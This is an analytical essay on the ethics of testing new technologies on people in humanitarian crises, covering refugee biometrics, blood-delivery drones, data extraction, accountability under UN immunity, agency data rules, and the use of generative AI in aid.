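Biometric registration has also made some aid quicker and easier to collect. In Jordan, Syrian refugees could withdraw cash from bank machines fitted with iris scanners, and about 630,000 had registered for the programme by January 2016. Chicago Policy Review reports quicker access to money and no major problems up to then. Andrew Harper of UNHCR, quoted in Biometric Update's *UN using IrisGuard iris recognition devices to aid Syrian refugees*, said that refugees could collect money when they chose, and that UNHCR no longer needed staff to buy, transport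 and store goods. Much of this benefit comes from giving cash instead of goods, and an ordinary bank card offers the same freedom. Unlike a card, an iris scan can't be lost and is hard for someone else to use.

The claimed savings are also hard to attribute to the scanner. UNHCR's *Afghanistan*, a note on the early iris programme, says that preventing identity fraud saved UN agencies millions of dollars. The scans identified some 600 repeat claimants among a quarter of a million returnees from Pakistan. Refusing them would have saved a million dollars only if each aid package was worth more than $1,600, but a package consisted of $5 to $30 in cash, household supplies and several months of food. Most of the claimed saving must therefore have come from people the scans deterred, or from other checks. UNHCR may be right about deterrence, but nobody counted how many people were deterred.

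UNHCR moved past trials of biometrics long ago. It reported using biometrics in 79 operations in 2022, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023), and Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric program facilitates cash aid delivery to 39k Afghan returnees* reports that at least 13 million people are enrolled in its current system. With so many people enrolled, it would be most useful to know how often the system wrongly refuses or delays aid, and how quickly staff correct these errors. The known failures come from scattered assessments and news reports, which are not enough to work out either.

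### Cargo drones

There is less evidence against cargo drones. *Do no harm* describes tests by Matternet, an American start-up. In Maseru, the capital of Lesotho, its drones carried blood samples from clinics to hospitals for HIV testing, after very little planning. In Lilongwe, Malawi, the company spent one week adapting its drones to the area and making sure they could fly safely over crowded districts, then held the first official launch the next week. In Papua New Guinea, Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical aid organisation, tried Matternet's drones in 2014 as part of its work on drug-resistant tuberculosis. The drones were faster than ground transport and local people welcomed them, but two of the six prototypes were lost, they could fly at most 28 kilometres, and people had to change the batteries.

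Losing a third of the aircraft would be unacceptable in a regular service, but a small trial with six prototypes is a reasonable way to find this out. The Lilongwe flights are more troubling because the people underneath bore the risk whether or not they needed a blood test. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald point out that a drone can fall on someone, and a lost sample delays treatment and exposes personal data. They report no injuries to patients or bystanders.

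They also discuss Sandvik's charge that drone companies use Africa to reach richer markets. They quote the founder of Zipline, an American company that delivers blood in Rwanda, who thought it "basically inevitable" that success there would speed up adoption in the United States. He was right, and in 2021 Zipline began delivering orders for Walmart in Arkansas. Whether the company exploited Rwandans depends on what they got in return.

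In *Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda* (The Lancet Global Health, 2022), Nisingizwe and colleagues analysed 12,733 orders that Zipline delivered between March 2017 and December 2019. The average delivery took about 50 minutes, 79 to 98 minutes less than their two estimates for the same journeys by road. After a year, 67% fewer blood units expired in hospitals, presumably because hospitals that can get blood quickly don't need to stock as much.

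This is good evidence of a benefit, with some limits. The road times were estimates, and other changes in how hospitals managed blood may have contributed to the fall in waste. The study did not measure how many patients survived because of the drones, so it cannot confirm the founder's talk of saving thousands of lives. Faster delivery also doesn't show that drones are worth the money, since a motorcycle or a larger blood store might do nearly as well for less at a hospital near a good road. The time saved varied widely with distance and road quality, so drones are likely to be most useful at remote hospitals. The question of cost has become more pressing now that public money is involved. In November 2025, the US State Department announced up to $150 million for Zipline to expand its African deliveries.

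*Do no harm* still described cargo drones as "only in a testing phase" when it appeared in October 2017, about a year after Zipline began flying in Rwanda. That description was fair for Matternet's prototypes but soon went out of date for Rwanda.

### From experimentation to extraction

The 2017 article called humanitarian experimentation "increasingly extractive", and Sandvik's *Humanitarian Extractivism* (2023) makes extraction its main subject. Sandvik argues that collecting data from people in crises shifts power towards states, companies and aid organisations. Her central idea is the "digital body", the set of records that stands in for a person and that they must have to receive aid. When agencies put millions of these records into connected databases, one leak or one agreement with a government can expose everyone in them, and the danger can outlast the crisis. Sandvik calls this the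 "centralisation of vulnerability".

One of her examples is Khushi Baby, a necklace for infants with a digital chip in it, which came out of a UNICEF design challenge. It grew into a biometric platform that collected data on babies, mothers, families and health workers. She argues that the aim had shifted from serving mothers and babies to gathering their data. The book also covers drones. In a note on the book, the German aid researcher Andrea Düchting praises its practical examples, such as the 2022 breach of ICRC data.

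"Extraction" describes the Rohingya and Kenyan cases better than "experimentation" does, because the term applies whether or not the technology is new. It describes blood deliveries in Rwanda badly. The drone company gains flight data and a reputation, but the hospital gets the blood, and patients don't have to provide an iris scan to receive it.

### Do the critics choose only harmful cases?

In *Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies*, a review essay published online by Ethics & International Affairs in February 2026, Larissa Fast objects that Sandvik's book and two others suffer from "some selection bias". She argues that they concentrate on harmful cases and leave mostly unanswered the question of what good the technology has done. Fast has worked with Sandvik and Jacobsen on a project called DoNoHarm. Her counterexamples come from the Ebola epidemic.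 Health workers without phone credit or internet access could not send reports, and others assumed that no reports meant no cases. Elsewhere, a text-messaging platform let organisations learn of rumours quickly and correct them by text and radio.

For cargo drones, the objection is largely right. The 2017 article relied on short trials and promoters' statements, and the best evidence from a working service, a study published in 2022, supports the opposite conclusion. The study came out too late for the article to consider, but anyone who repeats the article's account now should include it.

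The objection is weaker for biometrics. Selected cases can show that a harm is real and how it comes about, though not how common it is or whether refugees are better off overall, and the article used its cases only as illustrations. The cases are not marginal, since Fast herself notes that the big systems that recur in all three books hold a meaningful share of the sector's data. Quicker cash in Jordan does not offset what happened to the Rohingya, because different people received the benefit and UNHCR could have registered refugees without Myanmar receiving their data.

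Fast finds the Rohingya case understandable, though not excusable, because an agency needs a government's permission to work in its territory, and the government may demand data in return. According to her summary of Mirca Madianou's *Technocolonialism*, UNHCR itself shared the data with Myanmar, but Human Rights Watch found that Bangladesh passed it on. The difference matters for prevention because UNHCR's promise never to send data to Myanmar, even if kept, could not protect the refugees once Bangladesh had a copy.

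## What safeguards do the authors propose, and who is accountable when a trial goes wrong?

In *Do no harm*, Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald make six demands of any organisation that wants to use an untested tool in a crisis. They derive five from the duty to do no harm and the four humanitarian principles, and the sixth from the law.

Under the duty to do no harm, the organisation that introduces a tool bears the burden of proof. It has to define what harm the tool could cause and show evidence of the tool's effects, and the authors want public funding to depend on this. They accept that it is difficult to prove an untested tool harmless. When evidence is missing, the organisation has to wait, and refugees do not have to show that an iris scan endangers them. Agencies that used biometrics had not met this burden by 2017, when Oxfam commissioned a study from the consultancy The Engine Room.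 According to Biometric Update's *Oxfam approves policy to use biometrics in humanitarian programs*, the study found that agencies had not measured the fraud that biometrics were supposed to reduce. Without that figure, nobody could judge whether the technology was necessary or proportionate.

Under the principle of humanity, an organisation has to compare a new tool's expected effect with that of other aid. A chatbot that answers refugees' questions correctly would fail this test if spending the same money on interpreters would help more people. The principle also requires the organisation to give the people affected a "meaningful ability to hold implementers to account". The article gives little detail on how to do this, beyond calling for investment in local ways to resolve disputes.

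To be neutral and impartial, an organisation must be open about how it assesses needs, why it chose a tool and what results it expects. The authors give the example of a biometric system that favours one group, deliberately or not, when distributing relief. If the organisation publishes its criteria, people from other groups can challenge the system early.

Independence requires an organisation to find out who ultimately owns a partner company and what economic, political or military benefit the partner expects. One check at the start may not be enough, because companies change. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, includes a case study of OpenAI's path from nonprofit to defence contractor. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald concede that no such check can fully keep armies away from sensitive data once a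 project is digital.

Finally, Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald call for a legal analysis of what happens if the technology fails and what happens if it works. For iris scans, this would cover who is liable when the software wrongly refuses a refugee, and which authorities could lawfully demand the database if it is accurate.

Competition between agencies works against all six demands. Devidal (2024) argues in *Lost in digital translation?* that the wish to compete and stay relevant too often drives innovation in aid, and that the humanitarian principles become afterthoughts. Devidal is a policy adviser at the ICRC, so this criticism comes from inside the sector.

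### What medicine offers

The same three authors looked to medicine for a model in a 2017 essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Medicine developed its modern rules on human research after the Second World War. They include the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles from the late 1970s. The essay draws three requirements from these rules:

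- **Proportionality:** researchers balance an experiment's possible harms against its possible benefits to participants.
- **Informed consent:** people understand the experiment before they agree to join.
- **Due process:** researchers assess people's needs equally, let participants leave, and keep checking whether the methods are still justified.

This summary leaves out the Belmont Report's warning against choosing research subjects because they are easily available or in a weak position. The warning would have supported the authors' argument, since it is close to their own objection to treating refugees as suitable test subjects.

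The essay gives several reasons why the medical rules fit aid badly. The rules separate research, which aims to learn, from practice, which aims to help the patient, but an agency that tries a new tool in an emergency usually wants to do both. A doctor has a duty to put the patient first, while an aid agency may put a group's welfare ahead of an individual's. Medical practice is supposed to have a reasonable expectation of success, but agencies often cannot tell whether their expectations are reasonable. They also struggle to isolate the effect of one tool when so much else is changing. Finally, a person who refuses to take part may lose life-saving help.

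Two of the essay's legal claims are wrong or overstated. It says that research rules do not address the use of a method that nobody has researched, but the Belmont Report does. The report says that a procedure does not count as research merely because it is new or untested, though radically new procedures should "be made the object of formal research at an early stage". It also says that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed, so an agency could not escape review by saying that it also meant to help. But the commission that wrote the report declined, in a footnote, to set policy for social experiments, and a new system for registering refugees may be closer to a social experiment than to a medical one.

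The larger gap is in who has to follow the rules. The essay welcomes a January 2017 revision of the Common Rule, the American regulation on human research, which covers work funded by 16 federal departments and agencies. Many aid projects have no such funding. The revised rule also excludes some disease surveillance that a public health authority requests or authorises, including during disasters. The people running a project like the Ebola phone-data work might claim that exclusion.

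The second claim is that agreements made in life-threatening circumstances "are called contracts of adhesion and aren't valid". A contract of adhesion is a standard-form contract that one side drafts and the other can only accept or reject, such as the terms of a phone app. Courts often enforce these contracts. Duress is closer to what the authors mean, but it usually requires a wrongful threat, and an agency that offers food in return for a fingerprint may not have made one. A court might instead find that the terms were grossly unfair or that the agency abused its power over someone who depended on it. The authors are right that consent under such pressure is not ethically free, but a refugee who signed the form cannot count on a court to cancel it.

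The essay ends by proposing first steps that need no new treaty. Organisations could improve their procurement requirements, agree on common indicators of success, and set up research centres to test whether new approaches suit unstable places. Procurement is a sensible place to start because an agency can refuse to buy a tool that comes without evidence. Common indicators would help agencies learn from each other's failures, which is hard when one reports the number of people registered and another the number fed.

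### Who answers for the harm?

A patient injured in a badly run drug trial can often complain to an ethics committee or a regulator, and sue the sponsor. Someone harmed by a UN agency's new tool has fewer options. A 1946 convention prevents national courts from hearing a case against the UN unless the UN waives its immunity, but it also requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims.

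UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity from lawsuits. The UN apologised later that year and announced a plan to raise about $400 million for Haiti, but raised only a small part of it. A refugee who wanted to sue UNHCR over a false iris match would face the same legal barrier, although the peacekeepers in Haiti were not testing a technology.

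*Do no harm* argues that companies can use the UN's immunity to test new ideas, while the UN can leave research to companies without being directly accountable for it. The article gives no example of a company that escaped a claim in this way, and a company does not normally become immune by working for the UN. A company may still benefit, because the convention on UN immunity also protects the UN's archives. A claimant may therefore be unable to obtain the documents that show who decided what.

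Immunity can also protect refugees. In its biometrics policy, the ICRC (2019) requires outside organisations that process biometric data on its behalf to accept that its immunities cover the data, and to consult it before answering a government's request for access. Abolishing immunity would make it easier for refugees to sue an agency, but also easier for a hostile state to obtain their files. An independent body with the power to award compensation would give refugees a remedy without exposing their data.

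Charities generally have no such immunity and are subject to national law, but a country at war may have no regulator able to enforce it. IASC's *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), guidance agreed by the UN's forum for coordinating aid organisations, acknowledges that the law applies unevenly to UN bodies, international charities and local ones. It also lists a lack of accountability mechanisms among the sector's problems. If a local charity and the UN agency that funds it both mishandled the same person's data, the charity might therefore be the only one that had to answer in court.

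The people harmed may also be afraid to complain about an organisation that feeds them. *Do no harm* does not name anyone who obtained redress in its three cases, and Human Rights Watch reported no compensation for the Rohingya whose data reached Myanmar. The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) describes two people who lost aid. Razia, a woman in a Rohingya camp, was wrongly removed from a food register, but a chatbot passed her case to a human decision-maker and she was restored within a day. Azmat, an elderly man who could not update his biometrics, lost his aid and could reach nobody. Both stories may be illustrations rather than reported cases, but they suggest judging any such system by whether a person it cuts off can reach someone with the power to overrule it. People cut off by UNHCR's first iris scanners in Pakistan could not reach anyone with that power.

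### Rules adopted since 2017

The ICRC's biometrics policy comes closest to what Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald wanted. The ICRC spent 18 months drawing it up and reviewed every situation in which it was using biometric data or considering it. *Facilitating innovation, ensuring protection*, an ALNAP post about the policy, notes that biometrics feature prominently in the debate on "humanitarian experimentation".

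Before using biometrics, staff must establish that they could not achieve the same purpose without them. They must also assess the risks of each new project, unless an earlier assessment of a similar one applies. They must ask whether the ICRC and its partners could resist a government's demand for the data. The policy authorises fingerprints, facial images and DNA samples but not iris scans, which its annex places in the highest risk category because an iris image can reveal more about a person.

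The policy handles the problem of forced consent well. Its legal basis for collecting biometrics is the public interest and the ICRC's legitimate interests, rather than consent. It forbids staff to make biometrics a condition of any service, so anyone who objects must still receive the service. This protects people better than a clearer consent form would, because they lose nothing by refusing.

The ICRC may give biometric data to a government only if, among other conditions, the transfer serves someone's vital interests and a humanitarian obligation, and the person concerned, unless missing, knows of it and does not object. This rule alone would not have protected the Rohingya, because Bangladesh already held their data. Asking the question about resisting a government's demand would have revealed the danger before registration began.

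These protections may let some fraud go undetected. The ICRC lets aid recipients carry their biometric data on a card and keeps no database of it, so, as Swissinfo points out, it cannot check whether someone has registered twice. UNHCR's iris scans were meant to make that check possible. However, the ICRC also has no central file of aid recipients' biometrics for an army to seize. Hayes and Marelli (2023), who helped to draft the policy, describe it as ruling out central databases only in the short term.

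The inter-agency guidance has a wider reach but less force. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Policy*, aid workers in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the guidance's recommended actions, most often a protocol for sharing information. One action is a minimal standard, and aid workers can adopt a sharing protocol without questioning whether to collect the data.

Guidance on AI is newer and consists largely of recommendations. The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024. Devidal (2024) wrote in *Trying to square the circle* that aid organisations were struggling to find effective safeguards. Access Now's *Buyer beware* asks donors to push for better procurement and suggests that local communities audit the systems agencies propose to use.

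| Rules or guidance | Main safeguard | Who has to follow it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC biometrics policy, 2019 | Proof that biometrics are necessary; aid for those who refuse; independent review of complaints | ICRC staff, and partners by contract | Comparison with other uses of the money; compensation |
| IASC data guidance, 2023 | Shared procedures and templates for managing data | Nobody is legally bound | A body to enforce it |
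| ICRC professional standards, 2024 (digital chapter covers AI) | Proof of safety and effectiveness before use at scale | Organisations that adopt the standards | Definitions of "proven" and "at scale" |
| Access Now proposals on AI, 2026 | Closer scrutiny of suppliers; local audits | Nobody, since these are recommendations | Adoption and funding |

### Generative AI and the aid cuts

Eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Sandvik (2023) wrote in *Taking Stock* that the use of generative AI in aid already amounted to "a comprehensive and unprecedented mainstreaming of humanitarian experimentation". When she asked two chatbots about herself, Google's Bard listed prizes she had never won, and ChatGPT's answers denied that she had any law degrees. She pointed out that a similar error about a doctor or a refugee lawyer could make a community lose trust in them. Her main recommendation was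 that money and decision-making power go to accountability mechanisms run by people. This recommendation does not depend on chatbots' error rate, which has fallen a lot since then.

Sandvik and Lidén (2023), in *Ungovernable or Humanitarian Experimentation?*, asked whether law could hold aid organisations accountable. They found ethics codes weak because agencies police themselves, and quoted Meg Sattler's description of the sector as "self-monitored against non-enforceable standards for which nobody is held accountable". But they expected new laws to arrive slowly, and noted that the law of war covers little of everyday aid work. They concluded that aid organisations must themselves take responsibility for particular tools and for how AI changes the way they govern aid. In *Calibrating AI/d talk*, Sandvik (2025) still called AI's effects on the sector "transformative but unpredictable".

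Later evidence supports the 2023 claim about mainstreaming more for individual staff than for organisations. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) cites surveys from 2025 and January 2026 in which over 90% of respondents used AI tools, but fewer than a quarter worked where there was a formal policy. People who use AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. Coppi, who drew on 70 interviews, found that adoption by organisations was still slow and limited. Sandvik's phrase also covers uses that carry very different risks. An aid worker who tidies a grant application with a chatbot exposes refugees to little risk, but an agency that lets software decide who gets food exposes them to a great deal.

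AI also exposes a weakness in the 2017 demands, which depend on somebody deciding to introduce a tool. Coppi found that AI features often arrive through updates to software that an agency already uses. An agency that examines products only when buying them, and mainly on price, will never examine these features. Coppi therefore wants agencies to keep checking their suppliers' products after purchase. Small organisations will find this hard, especially since, according to *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, vendors keep control of infrastructure, standards and procurement.

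The aid cuts of 2025 made oversight harder to pay for. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, which had funded much of the sector's data and digital infrastructure, and other donors also cut their budgets. Alternatives Humanitaires calls AI the technology of "humanitarian austerity", because it is meant to help agencies do more with less. But the cuts also leave fewer people to check it. Coppi considers systems that agencies develop themselves from open-source software the safest option, but too expensive for most agencies in the near future. He warns that the cuts may make agencies more dependent on technology companies. The warning is a reasonable inference from interviews, though it does not measure how much oversight agencies have lost. Donors could make oversight a condition of their grants, but Sandvik and Jumbert, writing for PRIO, found no major donor country whose humanitarian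 policy dealt extensively with AI.

### Does demanding proof prevent trials?

The authors ask for proof before a tool is used "at scale", and say that the number of people it affects should grow with the evidence for it. On this reading, an agency could begin in a testing centre, move to a small trial in which everyone can still get aid by the old method, and expand only if the results meet limits it set beforehand. But the article's rule for publicly funded projects comes close to demanding complete proof before first use, which an agency could never provide if it can get proof only by using the tool.

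Medical researchers showed during the Ebola epidemic that a proper trial is possible in an emergency. In Guinea in 2015, they offered an experimental vaccine to people around new Ebola patients, immediately in some groups and three weeks later in others. From ten days after the groups were assigned, 16 people in the delayed groups fell ill with Ebola, but nobody who had been vaccinated immediately did. The trial gave doctors strong evidence within months, and everyone eligible was due to receive the vaccine. An agency could also introduce a registration system camp by camp and compare missed meals in camps that have it with those in camps still waiting.

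Small trials can miss rare errors. Suppose 300 people each use a new registration system once, and it wrongly refuses none of them. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so a rate above 1% is unlikely. But a rate of 0.5% would produce the same result more than a fifth of the time, and among 850,000 refugees it would mean 4,250 wrongful refusals. The agency therefore has to keep counting errors as it expands the system, and keep the old method available for people the new one refuses.

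Parts of this approach already exist. Coppi reports that the UN's computing centre has begun to offer agencies a "sandbox", an isolated environment for testing AI safely. *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026) argues that humanitarian groups should use AI, but only with evidence, oversight and strict safeguards. A sandbox can reveal software faults, but it cannot show how a tool performs in a camp where the power fails and families share one phone. A successful trial would not have kept the Rohingya's data from Myanmar either, so agencies also have to limit the data they collect and keep.
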